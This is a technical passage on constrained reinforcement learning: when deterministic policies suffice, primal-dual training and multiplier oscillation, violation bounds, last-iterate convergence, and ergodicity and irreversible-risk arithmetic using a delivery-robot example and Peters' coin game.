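An agent can also avoid randomising if its surroundings are random enough. Suppose each task arrives with a ticket number whose last two digits are equally likely to be anything from 00 to 99. The agent can work fast on tickets ending in 00 to 24 and carefully on the rest. This policy is deterministic, because the same ticket always gets the same treatment, but it has the same expected cost and reward as choosing fast work at random with probability 1/4. If the agent could see only the last digit, it could work fast on two digits out of ten and would earn 6.8. A finer-grained number lets it come closer to the budget. With a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it can match any proportion exactly, and for the budget of 1 it works fast whenever the number is below 1/4.

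*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) turns this idea into a general theorem. An MDP is *atomless* if, whatever the agent does, the probability of starting in or moving to any particular state is zero. A continuous reading satisfies this, because the chance of seeing exactly 0.25, say, is zero. In an atomless discounted MDP with a fixed distribution of starting states, bounded rewards and finitely many bounded costs, every policy has a stationary deterministic counterpart with exactly the same expected reward and expected costs. The theorem also covers *uniformly absorbing* problems, in which every run eventually stops and the chance of a very long run shrinks at a common rate under all policies.

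The proof depends on being able to change a policy gradually. As we raise the threshold in the queue from 0 to 1, "always careful" gradually becomes "always fast", and the expected cost rises continuously from 0 to 4. In a finite MDP, changing the action in one state can make the cost jump past the budget. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that in an atomless MDP such a continuous path connects any two deterministic policies. With a single expected total, deterministic policies can therefore reach every value between any two they achieve. Feinberg and Piunovskiy extend this result to several totals by reducing the number of dimensions one at a time.

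The result for one-step decisions is due to Dvoretzky and colleagues, who used a theorem of Lyapunov on dividing continuous quantities. Feinberg and colleagues extend it, under further conditions on growth and continuity, to discounted problems with unbounded rewards, such as models of consumption and investment. They find an optimal randomised policy and then "purify" it into a deterministic one.

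An agent can do better by using an informative reading than by flipping a coin. Suppose the reading u measures how difficult a task is, and working fast costs 8u, which still averages 4. If the agent ignores u and flips a coin, it can again work fast on only a quarter of its tasks without exceeding the cost limit. But if it works fast whenever u is below 1/2, the average cost is 1, because the area under 8u from 0 to 1/2 is 1. It then works fast on half of its tasks and earns 8.

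The theorem guarantees equal expectations, but individual runs are no safer. If the agent uses an irrelevant uniform reading, its costs vary from run to run exactly as they would with fresh coin tosses. The policy is easier to reproduce, since an auditor who knows the reading can work out the action. But it may be no easier to justify to a customer whose task got the fast treatment because of a meaningless digit. Customers who can influence their ticket numbers can also choose their treatment.

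Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, regard the atomless condition as mild for physical systems, where random disturbances are common. The condition is much less natural for software that moves between a limited number of discrete states, or for a machine that always starts from the same position. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, show that even without the condition, a mixture of at most d + 1 stationary deterministic policies can match any policy on d expected totals in uniformly absorbing problems. With a reward and one cost, d is 2, so the mixture has at most three policies, one more than an optimal policy needs.

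### Controllers that keep a limit in every state

Engineers rarely randomise the controllers they design for vehicles, robots and power systems, and often lose nothing by it. In *linear-quadratic control*, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and costs grow with the squares of the state and the action. Using a fair coin to choose between pushing with force 0 and force 2 gives an average squared force of 2, while always pushing with force 1 gives 1. Because the system is linear, the steady push also produces the average of the paths that the coin would have produced, and the quadratic cost of an average path is no larger than the average cost of the paths. Replacing each random push with its average therefore cannot raise any of the quadratic costs, including any whose expected total is limited.

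Rozada and colleagues' main example is such a problem. It adds a limit on a second quadratic total to a standard control problem with normally distributed noise. If the starting state also has a continuous distribution, the problem is atomless, so deterministic policies suffice by Feinberg and Piunovskiy's theorem too. Rozada and colleagues prove that the duality gap for deterministic policies is then zero.

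Other controllers enforce a limit at every step. A *control barrier function* gives each state a number that is zero or more when the state is safe, and the controller may not let this number fall too quickly. For a robot near a wall, the number could be the distance to the wall, and the rule could let the robot cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. A robot 10 metres away may then move at most 2 metres closer, and from 8 metres, at most 1.6. If its movements are exact, it never reaches the wall.

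A *safety filter* can apply this rule to any other controller. It leaves permitted actions unchanged and replaces a forbidden one with the nearest permitted action. For example, if the main controller outputs a move of 3 metres when the limit is 2, the robot moves 2 metres. In many standard models, exactly one permitted action is nearest, so the filter is deterministic. Randomising would not help with the safety limit here, because a cautious move at one step does not permit a forbidden move at another. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no controller can guarantee safety at every step. The designer then has to limit a probability or an average instead, and randomising may become useful again.

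### The price of insisting on a deterministic policy

For a finite problem with an expected-cost limit, linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with one limit. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and finding one would also provide such algorithms for thousands of other problems that lack them. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) attributes the NP-hardness proof to a 2000 paper by Eugene Feinberg.

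Finding the best deterministic plan can be hard in the same way as the knapsack problem. Suppose an agent has three tasks left and a total budget of 10. Working fast rather than carefully on the first task adds 7 to the reward and costs 6, while doing so on either of the others adds 5 and costs 5. The best randomised plan works fast on the first task and, with probability 0.8, on the second, for an expected gain of 11 at an expected cost of 10. Removing the randomisation by always working carefully on the second task reduces the gain to 7. But the best deterministic plan works carefully on the first task and fast on the other two, for a gain of 10. The best deterministic and randomised plans can thus differ in every decision, and with many tasks there are far too many combinations to try them all.

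McMahan and Zhu use the same comparison to show that finding an optimal policy under a limit on every run is NP-hard, even if the agent may randomise. Randomising does not help the agent under such a limit, so allowing it does not make the problem easier.

McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that with two limits, even finding a deterministic policy that meets both is NP-hard. Suppose an agent has to send each of a hundred jobs to one of two machines, and neither machine may receive more than half of the total work. A deterministic plan has to divide the work exactly in half, and deciding whether such a division exists is a classic NP-hard problem. Tossing a fair coin for each job meets both limits in expectation without any search, even if no exact division exists, though in that case one machine is overloaded in every run.

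These results concern the worst case, and McMahan's two papers show that approximate solutions can be found. The 2024 algorithm handles one limit, on either the expected cost or the cost of every run. It finds a policy that stays within this limit and earns a reward within any chosen error ε of the best deterministic policy's. The algorithm looks for the lowest-cost policy that achieves a given reward. At each step, the agent has a target for its future reward, picks an action and sets a new target for each state that might come next. The algorithm rounds these targets to keep their number manageable. Because it doesn't round costs, the rounding error never pushes the policy over the limit.

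The running time is polynomial as long as the rewards are not extremely large, and a version with a percentage error needs only non-negative rewards. The algorithm may still be slow, because the bound on its running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps, so doubling the length of the run multiplies the bound by 128. The guarantee is also only relative to other deterministic policies, so the owner may still be giving up the extra reward that randomising would have added.

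McMahan's 2025 algorithm handles several limits at once, including limits on probabilities. The policy it finds earns at least as much as the best policy that meets every limit, but it may exceed each limit by up to ε. The costs must not be too large, and there must be few limits, because each one raises the exponents in the running time. In a small test on knapsack problems, the algorithm almost always stayed within the limit.

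An owner who cannot accept any excess could run this algorithm with the budget lowered by ε, but that can greatly reduce the gain. In the three-task example, lowering the budget from 10 to 9.9 reduces the best deterministic gain from 10 to 7, because the second and third tasks no longer fit within the budget together. The best randomised gain falls only from 11 to 10.9. An owner who can tolerate a small excess may do better to accept it openly than to lower the budget.

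With one limit, there is also a quick way to get a deterministic policy that meets it. A basic solution of the linear programme randomises between two actions in at most one state, and always taking one of those actions there gives a deterministic policy. At least one of the two policies formed this way meets the limit. In the two-type queue, this lowers the reward from 8 to 7.5. *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* takes a related approach, adjusting a deterministic schedule for its roadside units until it is close to the limit. It tries several rules for choosing the next change so that the result does not depend on one arbitrary order.

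### Switching off the randomness after training

Learning algorithms often need randomness to try out different actions, even if the finished agent should be deterministic. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) add noise to a deterministic policy, either to its actions or to its parameters. They train the noisy policy under its cost limits and then switch off the noise. Their method handles continuous actions and several limits, and they prove that it converges to the best deterministic policy under certain conditions.

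Two of these conditions matter most for trusting the result. The first is that small changes in actions or parameters cause only small changes in expected reward and cost, so that removing a little noise cannot change the cost much. The second is that there is a policy and a set of multipliers such that neither the learner choosing the policy nor an opponent choosing the multipliers could gain by changing only its own choice. The original queue fails the first condition because it has no action between working fast and working carefully. No deterministic policy for the queue satisfies the second, because the duality gap is 1. Montenegro and colleagues also tested the method on simulated control tasks and found it effective compared with existing algorithms, particularly when they deployed the deterministic policy.

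Rozada and colleagues avoid the switch by training a deterministic policy from the start, and demonstrate this on robot navigation and fluid control. Montenegro and colleagues point out that such a learner depends on noise in its surroundings to encounter new situations. The amount of data required for its guarantee also grows with the 18th power of the inverse of the error, so halving the error multiplies it by about 260,000.

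When actions are discrete, people often remove the randomness by testing or running only the most likely action in each state, which can break the budget. Suppose the queue agent has a budget of 3 per task. Its best policy is to work fast with probability 3/4, for an average reward of 9 and an average cost of 3. An agent that always takes the most likely action works fast on every task, which raises the cost to 4, a third over the budget. The reward also rises to 10, so anyone who looks only at the reward will think the change was an improvement.

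Making the probabilities more extreme causes a milder version of the same problem. For example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 and rescales them to add up to 1. The agent then works fast on 90% of tasks, and its expected cost is 3.6.

The opposite mistake can let an unsafe agent pass its test. Suppose the budget is 1 and a badly trained agent works fast with probability 0.4. Its most likely action is to work carefully, so testing only that action gives a cost of 0. When the agent is deployed with randomness, its average cost is 1.6 per task.

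The damage can be much larger if actions affect later states. Suppose a stuck agent has a 10% chance of asking for help at each step, and otherwise tries again at a cost of 1. It gets out after ten steps on average, but if it always takes its likeliest action, it never asks for help and its cost grows without limit. Tests therefore have to run the agent with the same sampling settings it will have in deployment. If the deployed agent must be deterministic, its designers should apply the cost limit when choosing the deterministic policy, then measure that policy's cost.

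## Training the policy when the model is unknown

Linear programming requires the reward and cost of every action and the probability of every next state. Designers rarely know all of these for an agent that deals with people, websites or machines. They can instead use *reinforcement learning*, which lets the agent try actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy according to the results. To keep the expected cost within a budget, they often use *primal-dual* training, which adjusts the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together.

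### Adjusting the policy and the price

Each round of training has three steps. The agent runs its current policy for a while, and the learning algorithm records the rewards and costs. The algorithm then changes the policy to increase

reward − λ × (cost − budget),

where λ is the current multiplier. With λ fixed, this is an ordinary problem without a limit, so any reinforcement learning method can work on it. Many methods make one small change per round, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than average. Finally, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

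new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − budget)),

where η is the step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price, which rises while the cost is above the budget and can fall once the policy is safely below it. If the price reacts too slowly, the policy goes on exceeding the budget, and if it reacts too strongly, the policy becomes overcautious.

Nearly all the guarantees for this kind of training assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* that if a policy's expected cost is ξ below the budget, the optimal multiplier is at most the reward that policy gives up, compared with the best policy within the budget, divided by ξ. In the queue, always working carefully gives up 1 unit of reward and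 stays 1 below the budget, so the multiplier never needs to exceed 1. Many algorithms use a bound of this kind to cap the multiplier.

### No price singles out the mix

In the queue, the adjusted value is 10 − 3λ for working fast and 6 + λ for working carefully. When λ is below 1, the agent does best by always working fast, and when it is above 1, by always working carefully. When λ is 1, the agent is indifferent between the two and any mix of them, so no value of λ makes working fast on a quarter of tasks better than every other policy.

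Suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier in every round, the step size is 0.1 and the multiplier starts at 0. The agent works fast for four rounds, which raises the multiplier to 1.2. If it breaks the tie at 1 in favour of working carefully, it then works carefully for three rounds, which lowers the multiplier to 0.9. One fast round raises it back to 1.2, and the cycle of three careful rounds and one fast round repeats forever. The agent works fast in a quarter of the rounds, as it should, but none of the policies it uses is the right one. A step size of 0.01 eventually keeps the multiplier between 0.99 and 1.02, but the agent still switches between working fast and working carefully.

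Algorithms that change the policy gradually have a smoother version of the same problem. With one standard update rule and very small steps, the probability of working fast oscillates around 1/4 and the price oscillates around 1, and the swings don't shrink.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two limits. An agent moves between a base and two regions it has to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

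Suppose we replace the two limits with rewards for being in each region, while time at the base earns 1. If both region rewards are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time, leaving too little time for the regions. If one region's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one.

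Because randomised policies have no duality gap, the right multiplier gives the correct value of the best reward achievable within the limits, but it may not identify a policy that earns this reward while staying within them. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the mistake of treating the constrained problem as an ordinary one with a fixed multiplier the "scalarization fallacy". Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the problem arises whenever the best policy has to randomise, because under a fixed multiplier such a policy can at best tie with a deterministic one.

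### Keeping the multiplier running after training

As a remedy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multiplier part of the state. During training, the agent sees many combinations of state and multiplier and learns the best policy for each multiplier value. It updates the multiplier only at deployment, where it starts with a multiplier of 0, acts for a fixed number of steps, updates the multiplier from the costs it has just incurred, and continues with the policy for the new value.

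The long-run average cost of each run then provably stays within the limit with probability one. The expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible difference between the cost of one step and the budget. The proof assumes that some policy is strictly within every limit and that each stretch between updates gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's cost. A variant drops the second assumption but requires stretches of suitable length.

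In the queue, an agent that updates its multiplier after every task with a step size of 0.1 works fast on tasks 1 to 4 and then on tasks 8, 12, 16 and so on. This is almost the earlier timetable, with the multiplier as the counter. After 1,000 tasks the agent has worked fast on 253 of them, for an average cost of 1.012. B is 3, so by the theorem the agent loses at most 0.45 units of reward per task. A step size of 0.01 reduces this bound to 0.045, but the agent then works fast on the first 34 tasks in a row while the multiplier climbs from 0 to 1. A deployment that ended there would have cost four times its budget. Starting the multiplier near 1 avoids most of these early fast tasks. Like the timetable's counter, the multiplier must be saved across restarts.

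Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements. The researchers also ran ordinary primal-dual training on the small monitoring problem. The policy switched about 8,000 trial runs after the Lagrange multiplier crossed 1, because the agent had to relearn what to do at the new value. The multiplier overshot in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger. An agent that has already learned a policy for every multiplier value can switch at once.

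*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates a multiplier between episodes at deployment. The multiplier is capped at the highest tested value at which the agent still earns more than 75% of its unpenalised reward. A cap chosen to protect reward could be too low to enforce a strict budget. In the queue, any cap below 1 would leave the agent always working fast. In the paper's training tasks, though, the average multiplier peaked between a quarter and a half of the cap, then slowly declined.

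### What the average over training covers

Most designers want to stop training and deploy a fixed policy, but the usual guarantee for primal-dual training does not apply to that policy. Ding and colleagues prove in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* that after T rounds, the reward shortfall and the excess cost, each averaged over all T policies, are at most a constant divided by √T. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound, regardless of the number of states and actions. But the policies can differ sharply from one round to the next. In the queue, the policy from round 1,000 always works fast and costs 4 per task, while the policy from round 1,001 always works carefully.

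An operator can deploy the average by saving every policy from training and drawing one at random for each run. This is a mixture policy, and its runs can differ as widely as those of the queue agent that draws once at the start. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing all the policies takes a lot of memory and that the drawn policy may exceed the limits significantly. Practitioners therefore usually deploy the final policy and give up the guarantee.

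In the queue, we could average the probabilities of working fast. With more states, the average has to weight each policy by how often it visits each state. The averaged policy may also be hard to store when each policy is a neural network, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues know of no general way to avoid storing the whole sequence of policies.

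### Errors that cancel

The same averaging can hide harm during training, which matters if the agent learns on real tasks. Researchers measure learning by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy within the limits, and by the total violation of each limit. If c₁, c₂, … are the expected costs of the policies used in successive rounds and d is the budget, the *weak* violation is the sum of the differences cₖ − d, so rounds below the budget can cancel rounds above it. The *strong* violation adds up only the positive differences.

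After 1,000 rounds of the training cycle described above, with a step size of 0.1, the queue agent's weak violation is 12. Its strong violation is 759, because 253 rounds exceed the budget by 3 each. With more training, the weak violation per round shrinks towards zero, but the strong violation per round stays near 0.75. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) compares this to driving a vehicle into a wall and then driving too cautiously in the next episode, which doesn't undo the crash.

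Algorithms based on linear programming already had good bounds on strong regret and violation, but they require a lot of computation when there are many states. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) uses a multiplier and obtains bounds that grow with √K over K episodes. The learner first repeats a policy that its designers already know is strictly within the limits, and then has to solve a harder problem than usual in each episode.

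The 2024 paper gives the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with a strong guarantee. The algorithm adds a small bonus for randomness to the reward and pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero, which damps the swings. Strong regret and strong violation then grow no faster than K^0.93, apart from constants and logarithms. The share of episodes that exceed a limit by more than any fixed amount therefore goes to zero, but the bound on the average violation shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

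Müller and colleagues also tested the algorithm on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps. The plain primal-dual method kept breaking the limit throughout the runs, while the new one settled. A higher learning rate made the plain method's swings faster but not smaller. The new method did much better than its bound, but only with settings chosen by experiment, because the settings from the proof need very many episodes to help.

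Ding and colleagues' 1/√T average corresponds to a weak total that grows as √T. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) achieves the same growth for the strong totals. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000, while T^0.93 is about 380,000. The paper's algorithm sets the multiplier to zero when an optimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit, and to a fixed high value otherwise. Choosing that value requires knowing by how much the safest policy stays within the limits.

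Even a strong guarantee allows some unsafe episodes. Müller and colleagues note that an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings cannot tell that an action is unsafe without trying it. An operator who cannot accept unsafe episodes has to supply a known safe policy or let the agent learn in a simulator.

### Making the last policy the right one

An algorithm has *last-iterate convergence* if the policies themselves approach the best policy, so the operator can stop training and keep the last policy. The usual way to achieve this is *entropy regularisation*, which encourages the agent to randomise by adding t times the entropy of its choice to the reward, where t is the *temperature*. The entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of the actions. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

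In the queue, the best probability p of working fast at price λ then satisfies

p / (1 − p) = exp(4(1 − λ)/t).

The probability of working fast now falls smoothly as λ rises, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. It equals 1/4 when the right side is 1/3, which happens at λ = 1 + (t/4) ln 3, or about 1 + 0.275t. At that value of λ, working fast on a quarter of tasks is the only optimal policy, so finding λ also gives the policy.

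The temperature affects how large the price steps can be. With t = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update removes about 30% of the remaining error once the price is close to 1.275. With t = 0.1, the same step overshoots and the swings return, so the step size has to be below about 0.067. A high temperature makes training more stable, but it can reduce reward by making the agent randomise where it shouldn't. In the queue with two types of task, a temperature of 1 leads the agent to work fast on about 85% of B tasks and 29% of A tasks, which earns about 7.85 per task instead of 8. At t = 0.1 the loss is negligible. Getting close to the best policy therefore takes a low temperature, small steps and many updates.

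*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines entropy with a step that shrinks the multiplier λ towards zero. In each round, the algorithm multiplies λ by 1 − ημ, where μ is a small number, before applying the usual update. This speeds up convergence, but the cost settles at μλ above the budget. With t = 1 and μ = 0.01, the queue agent would exceed its budget by about 0.013. Training with a slightly lower budget can correct for this, and Ding and colleagues prove that such a margin can bring the last policy of their own methods fully within the limit.

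Lu and colleagues' earlier paper, from May 2026, uses an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a penalty on the square of the excess expected cost. In the queue, all mixes tie at a price of 1, and the squared penalty favours the one whose expected cost is exactly 1. But the penalty depends on the policy's overall expected cost, so the value of an action changes whenever the policy changes. The algorithm has to solve this harder problem approximately before each price update.

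The table compares how many policy updates these methods need to bring both the reward shortfall and the excess cost below ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. All of them assume that at least one policy is strictly within the limits.

| Method | Updates needed | Increase when ε is halved | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, entropy | 1/ε^6 | 64 times | proved for one limit; every action keeps a minimum probability |
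| Müller and colleagues, entropy | 1/ε^10 | 1,024 times | runs of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε^6 | 64 times | runs can start in any state; inner loop before each price update |
| Lu and colleagues, entropy, one policy update per price update | 1/ε^5 | 32 times | none |
| The same, with a good initial policy | 1/ε^3.5 | about 11 times | accurate solution for the first price |
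| The same, with an inner loop | 1/ε^2 | 4 times | accurate solution for every price |

The October paper's main advance is removing the requirement that every state be a possible starting state. An agent that always starts from the same screen or position doesn't meet that condition. An older method with an inner loop already needed only about 1/ε^2 updates, but its proof relied on the condition. The October paper also covers methods that make K policy updates per price update. With a good initial policy, the exponent on 1/ε is 2 + 3/2^K, so going from one policy update to two reduces it from 3.5 to 2.75.

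Ding and colleagues also propose an "optimistic" method, which uses the latest gradient to predict the next one. The number of updates it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of 1/ε. But the proof requires all optimal policies to have the same state-visit frequencies, and Lu and colleagues warn that the constants in the bound may be arbitrarily large.

All these counts are worst-case upper bounds, and the main results assume that the learning algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. Estimating values from trial runs adds error. Lu and colleagues tested their October method on a problem with one state and two actions, much like the queue. It settled without oscillating, while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating. It also converged fastest among the last-iterate methods they compared on a small problem, but they leave large control tasks to future work.

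### Evidence from simulated robots

Experiments with neural networks mostly use simulated robots, which earn reward for moving or reaching goals and incur costs for unsafe behaviour. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that swings in the ordinary multiplier caused violations during training. They treated the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated excess cost, so they added a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. In the queue, with gradual policy updates and small steps, the term for the current excess is enough to make the probability and the multiplier stop circling and converge to 1/4 and 1.

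Damping doesn't guarantee a good policy. In Ding and colleagues' test on a small problem, the plain method's last policy broke the limit. Stooke and colleagues' controller avoided the swings and met the limit, but its reward was far below the best possible. The entropy method also met the limit and lost only a little reward.

Papers from 2026 still report swings in the standard methods. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. In simulation, this reduces the swings during training and outperforms earlier multiplier methods. *CSPO* (2026) explicitly aims for quick recovery from violations and smaller swings in its tests on nine robot tasks.

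The augmented Lagrangian also does well in these simulations. Lu and colleagues report results comparable to heavily engineered standard methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of such tasks. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state and finds fewer violations during training. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), the augmented version has a steadier multiplier and reaches the safety threshold sooner. The squared penalty adds little computation. In the same paper's timing test, a standard algorithm took about 10 seconds with or without it.

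These results are probably better evidence about delays in training than about the need to randomise. The robots choose from a continuous range of forces or speeds, so a deterministic policy may be enough for them. An agent that chooses between a few distinct actions is more like the queue, where a steady multiplier can still leave the policy at one extreme. For such an agent, a low average cost over the last part of training may come from policies that alternate between the extremes.

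## Checking whether a single deployment gets the average

Training that works as intended produces a policy whose expected cost is within the budget. Someone who deploys a single copy of the agent sees only one run, and wants its average cost to be close to the expected cost. It may not be if the run enters states it cannot leave, if its gains and losses multiply instead of adding up, or if it ends before its average has settled. It makes sense to check for these problems in this order, because a longer run helps only with the last.

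### States the run cannot leave

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process *asymptotically ergodic* if, with probability one,

lim (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T = lim E[r_t],

as T and t grow without end. The left side is one run's average over time. The right side is the average over many runs at a single late moment.

They prove that this holds under two conditions. The proof covers a fixed policy in a finite MDP whose transition probabilities never change, with each reward depending only on the action and the resulting transition. The states then form a Markov chain, which must be unichain, meaning that it has a single set of recurring states, and aperiodic, meaning that it doesn't return to its states in a fixed cycle. From any starting state, the probabilities of being in each state approach one long-run distribution, which determines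 the right side. The shares of time that a single run spends in each state approach the same distribution, which determines the left side. The argument is the same for costs.

Only the right side requires aperiodicity. If all copies of the queue agent follow the same timetable, their expected cost keeps switching between 0 and 4, so it has no limit, but each copy's average cost over time still converges.

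To check a policy, we can draw an arrow for every transition it allows and look for sets of states with no arrow leading out. The policy passes if a run can reach only one such set. The states in the drawing must include everything that stays fixed during a run, even if the designer didn't treat it as part of the state. Examples are a mixture policy's single draw at the start, which permanently separates runs into groups, and the place of deployment. Baumann and colleagues describe a robot that may end up in a small town or a big city, where the risks differ, and note that a policy chosen for the average of the two may be wrong in both.

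The theorem also stops applying if the transition probabilities drift, so an agent that passed the check may later fail it. Drift happens when the environment changes, when other agents learn and adapt, or when the world is too complicated for the agent's model and so appears to change.

### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues illustrate the danger with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route around the crowd takes 20 steps. The direct route earns an average of 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points per trip, and the safe route earns 80. The direct route therefore has the higher average per trip, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing after that.

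The example is part of a case against maximising expected reward, but expectation is not at fault here.

 

Over n trips, the direct route's expected total is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ),

because the robot has to survive every earlier trip to earn anything on the next. After 22 trips this is 1,767 points, just ahead of the safe route's 1,760. After 23 trips the safe route leads by a point, and after 100 it has 8,000 points against about 5,650. The direct route can never pass 8,910, however long the run. If we count time instead of trips, the direct route does better for longer, because it fits in twice as many deliveries. The safe route then takes the lead after about 1,900 time steps.

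So the mistake is to count points per trip. The figure of 89 points leaves out what a destroyed robot would have earned on later trips. The expected total over the robot's whole working life includes that loss, and it is higher for the safe route.

A discount factor can bring the mistake back. At γ = 0.9 per trip, the direct route has an expected discounted total of about 817, compared with 800 for the safe route. At γ = 0.95, the totals are about 1,497 and 1,600. The safe route has the higher total once γ exceeds about 0.92, so the robot's survival can depend on a number that designers often choose for convenience.

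The robot example also shows how limited the theorem's guarantee is. If the robot always takes the direct route, every run ends in one recurring state, "destroyed", so the policy passes the check. Each run does get the expected long-run average, but that average is zero. If the robot instead takes the direct route ten times and the safe route from then on, no run gets the expected average. About 9.6% of robots are destroyed during the first ten trips and average 0 points per trip in the long run, while the rest average 80, so the expected long-run average is about 72.

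A limit on long-run average cost can fail to restrict destruction. If the designer assigns a cost only once, when the crowd destroys the robot, the long-run average of that cost is zero in every run, because a single cost is averaged over unlimited time. The designer would have to assign a cost to every later trip the robot can't make, or limit the probability of destruction directly.

### Small risks over a long run

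The same accounting applies to any agent with a small chance of doing something irreversible. Suppose the chance is one in 10,000 at each interaction, independently of the others. The probability of at least one accident in 10,000 interactions is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If each interaction independently carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% after 100 interactions, about 10% after 1,000 and over 99% after 50,000. To keep the risk over 10,000 interactions down to 1%, the chance of failure at each one has to be about one in a million.

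The chance of an accident over a whole run depends heavily on whether failures are independent across interactions. If one copy in 10,000 has a defect that makes it fail at once, and the others never fail, that chance is one in 10,000. A test that reports only the failure rate across first interactions would give the same result for this fleet as for one in which 63% of copies will eventually have an accident.

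An average cost doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the accident costs 5,000 and nothing else costs anything. Over 10,000 interactions, the expected cost is about 0.32 per interaction, well within a budget of 1. Most deployments have the accident, but a run that has it once still averages 0.5 per interaction, which is also within the budget.

Testing for risks this small takes a lot of data. If an agent has no accidents in about 30,000 independent test interactions, its owner can be 95% confident that the chance of an accident per interaction is below one in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million interactions without an accident. The tests also have to resemble deployment, which is hard when the accident depends on an unusual situation.

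### Gains and losses that multiply

An agent can fail to get the average even if it never gets stuck. In a game that Baumann and colleagues take from the physicist Ole Peters, an agent starts with 100 and stakes some fraction of what it has on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%.

If the agent stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% a round. After two rounds it has 225, 90, 90 or 36, with equal probability. The mean is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are below the starting 100. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical run shrinks by about 5% a round. After 1,000 rounds the expected wealth is about 10²³, but only about one run in 7,000 ends above 100. Almost all of the expected wealth comes from a few runs with very large gains, and as the game goes on these runs become rarer and their gains larger.

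The theorem doesn't cover this game, because each reward depends on the rewards before it. Adding wealth to the state makes the process Markov again, but wealth can take infinitely many values and never settles into a long-run distribution. Baumann and colleagues point out that the long-run average reward still favours staking everything, because that criterion also takes an expectation first.

For a stake of a fraction f, the typical growth factor per round is

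√[(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f)] = √(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²).

This is highest at f = 1/4, where wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round, or nearly 500-fold over 1,000 rounds. At f = 1/2 wealth typically stays level, and above that it typically shrinks. Staking a quarter follows the Kelly criterion, a betting rule from 1956.

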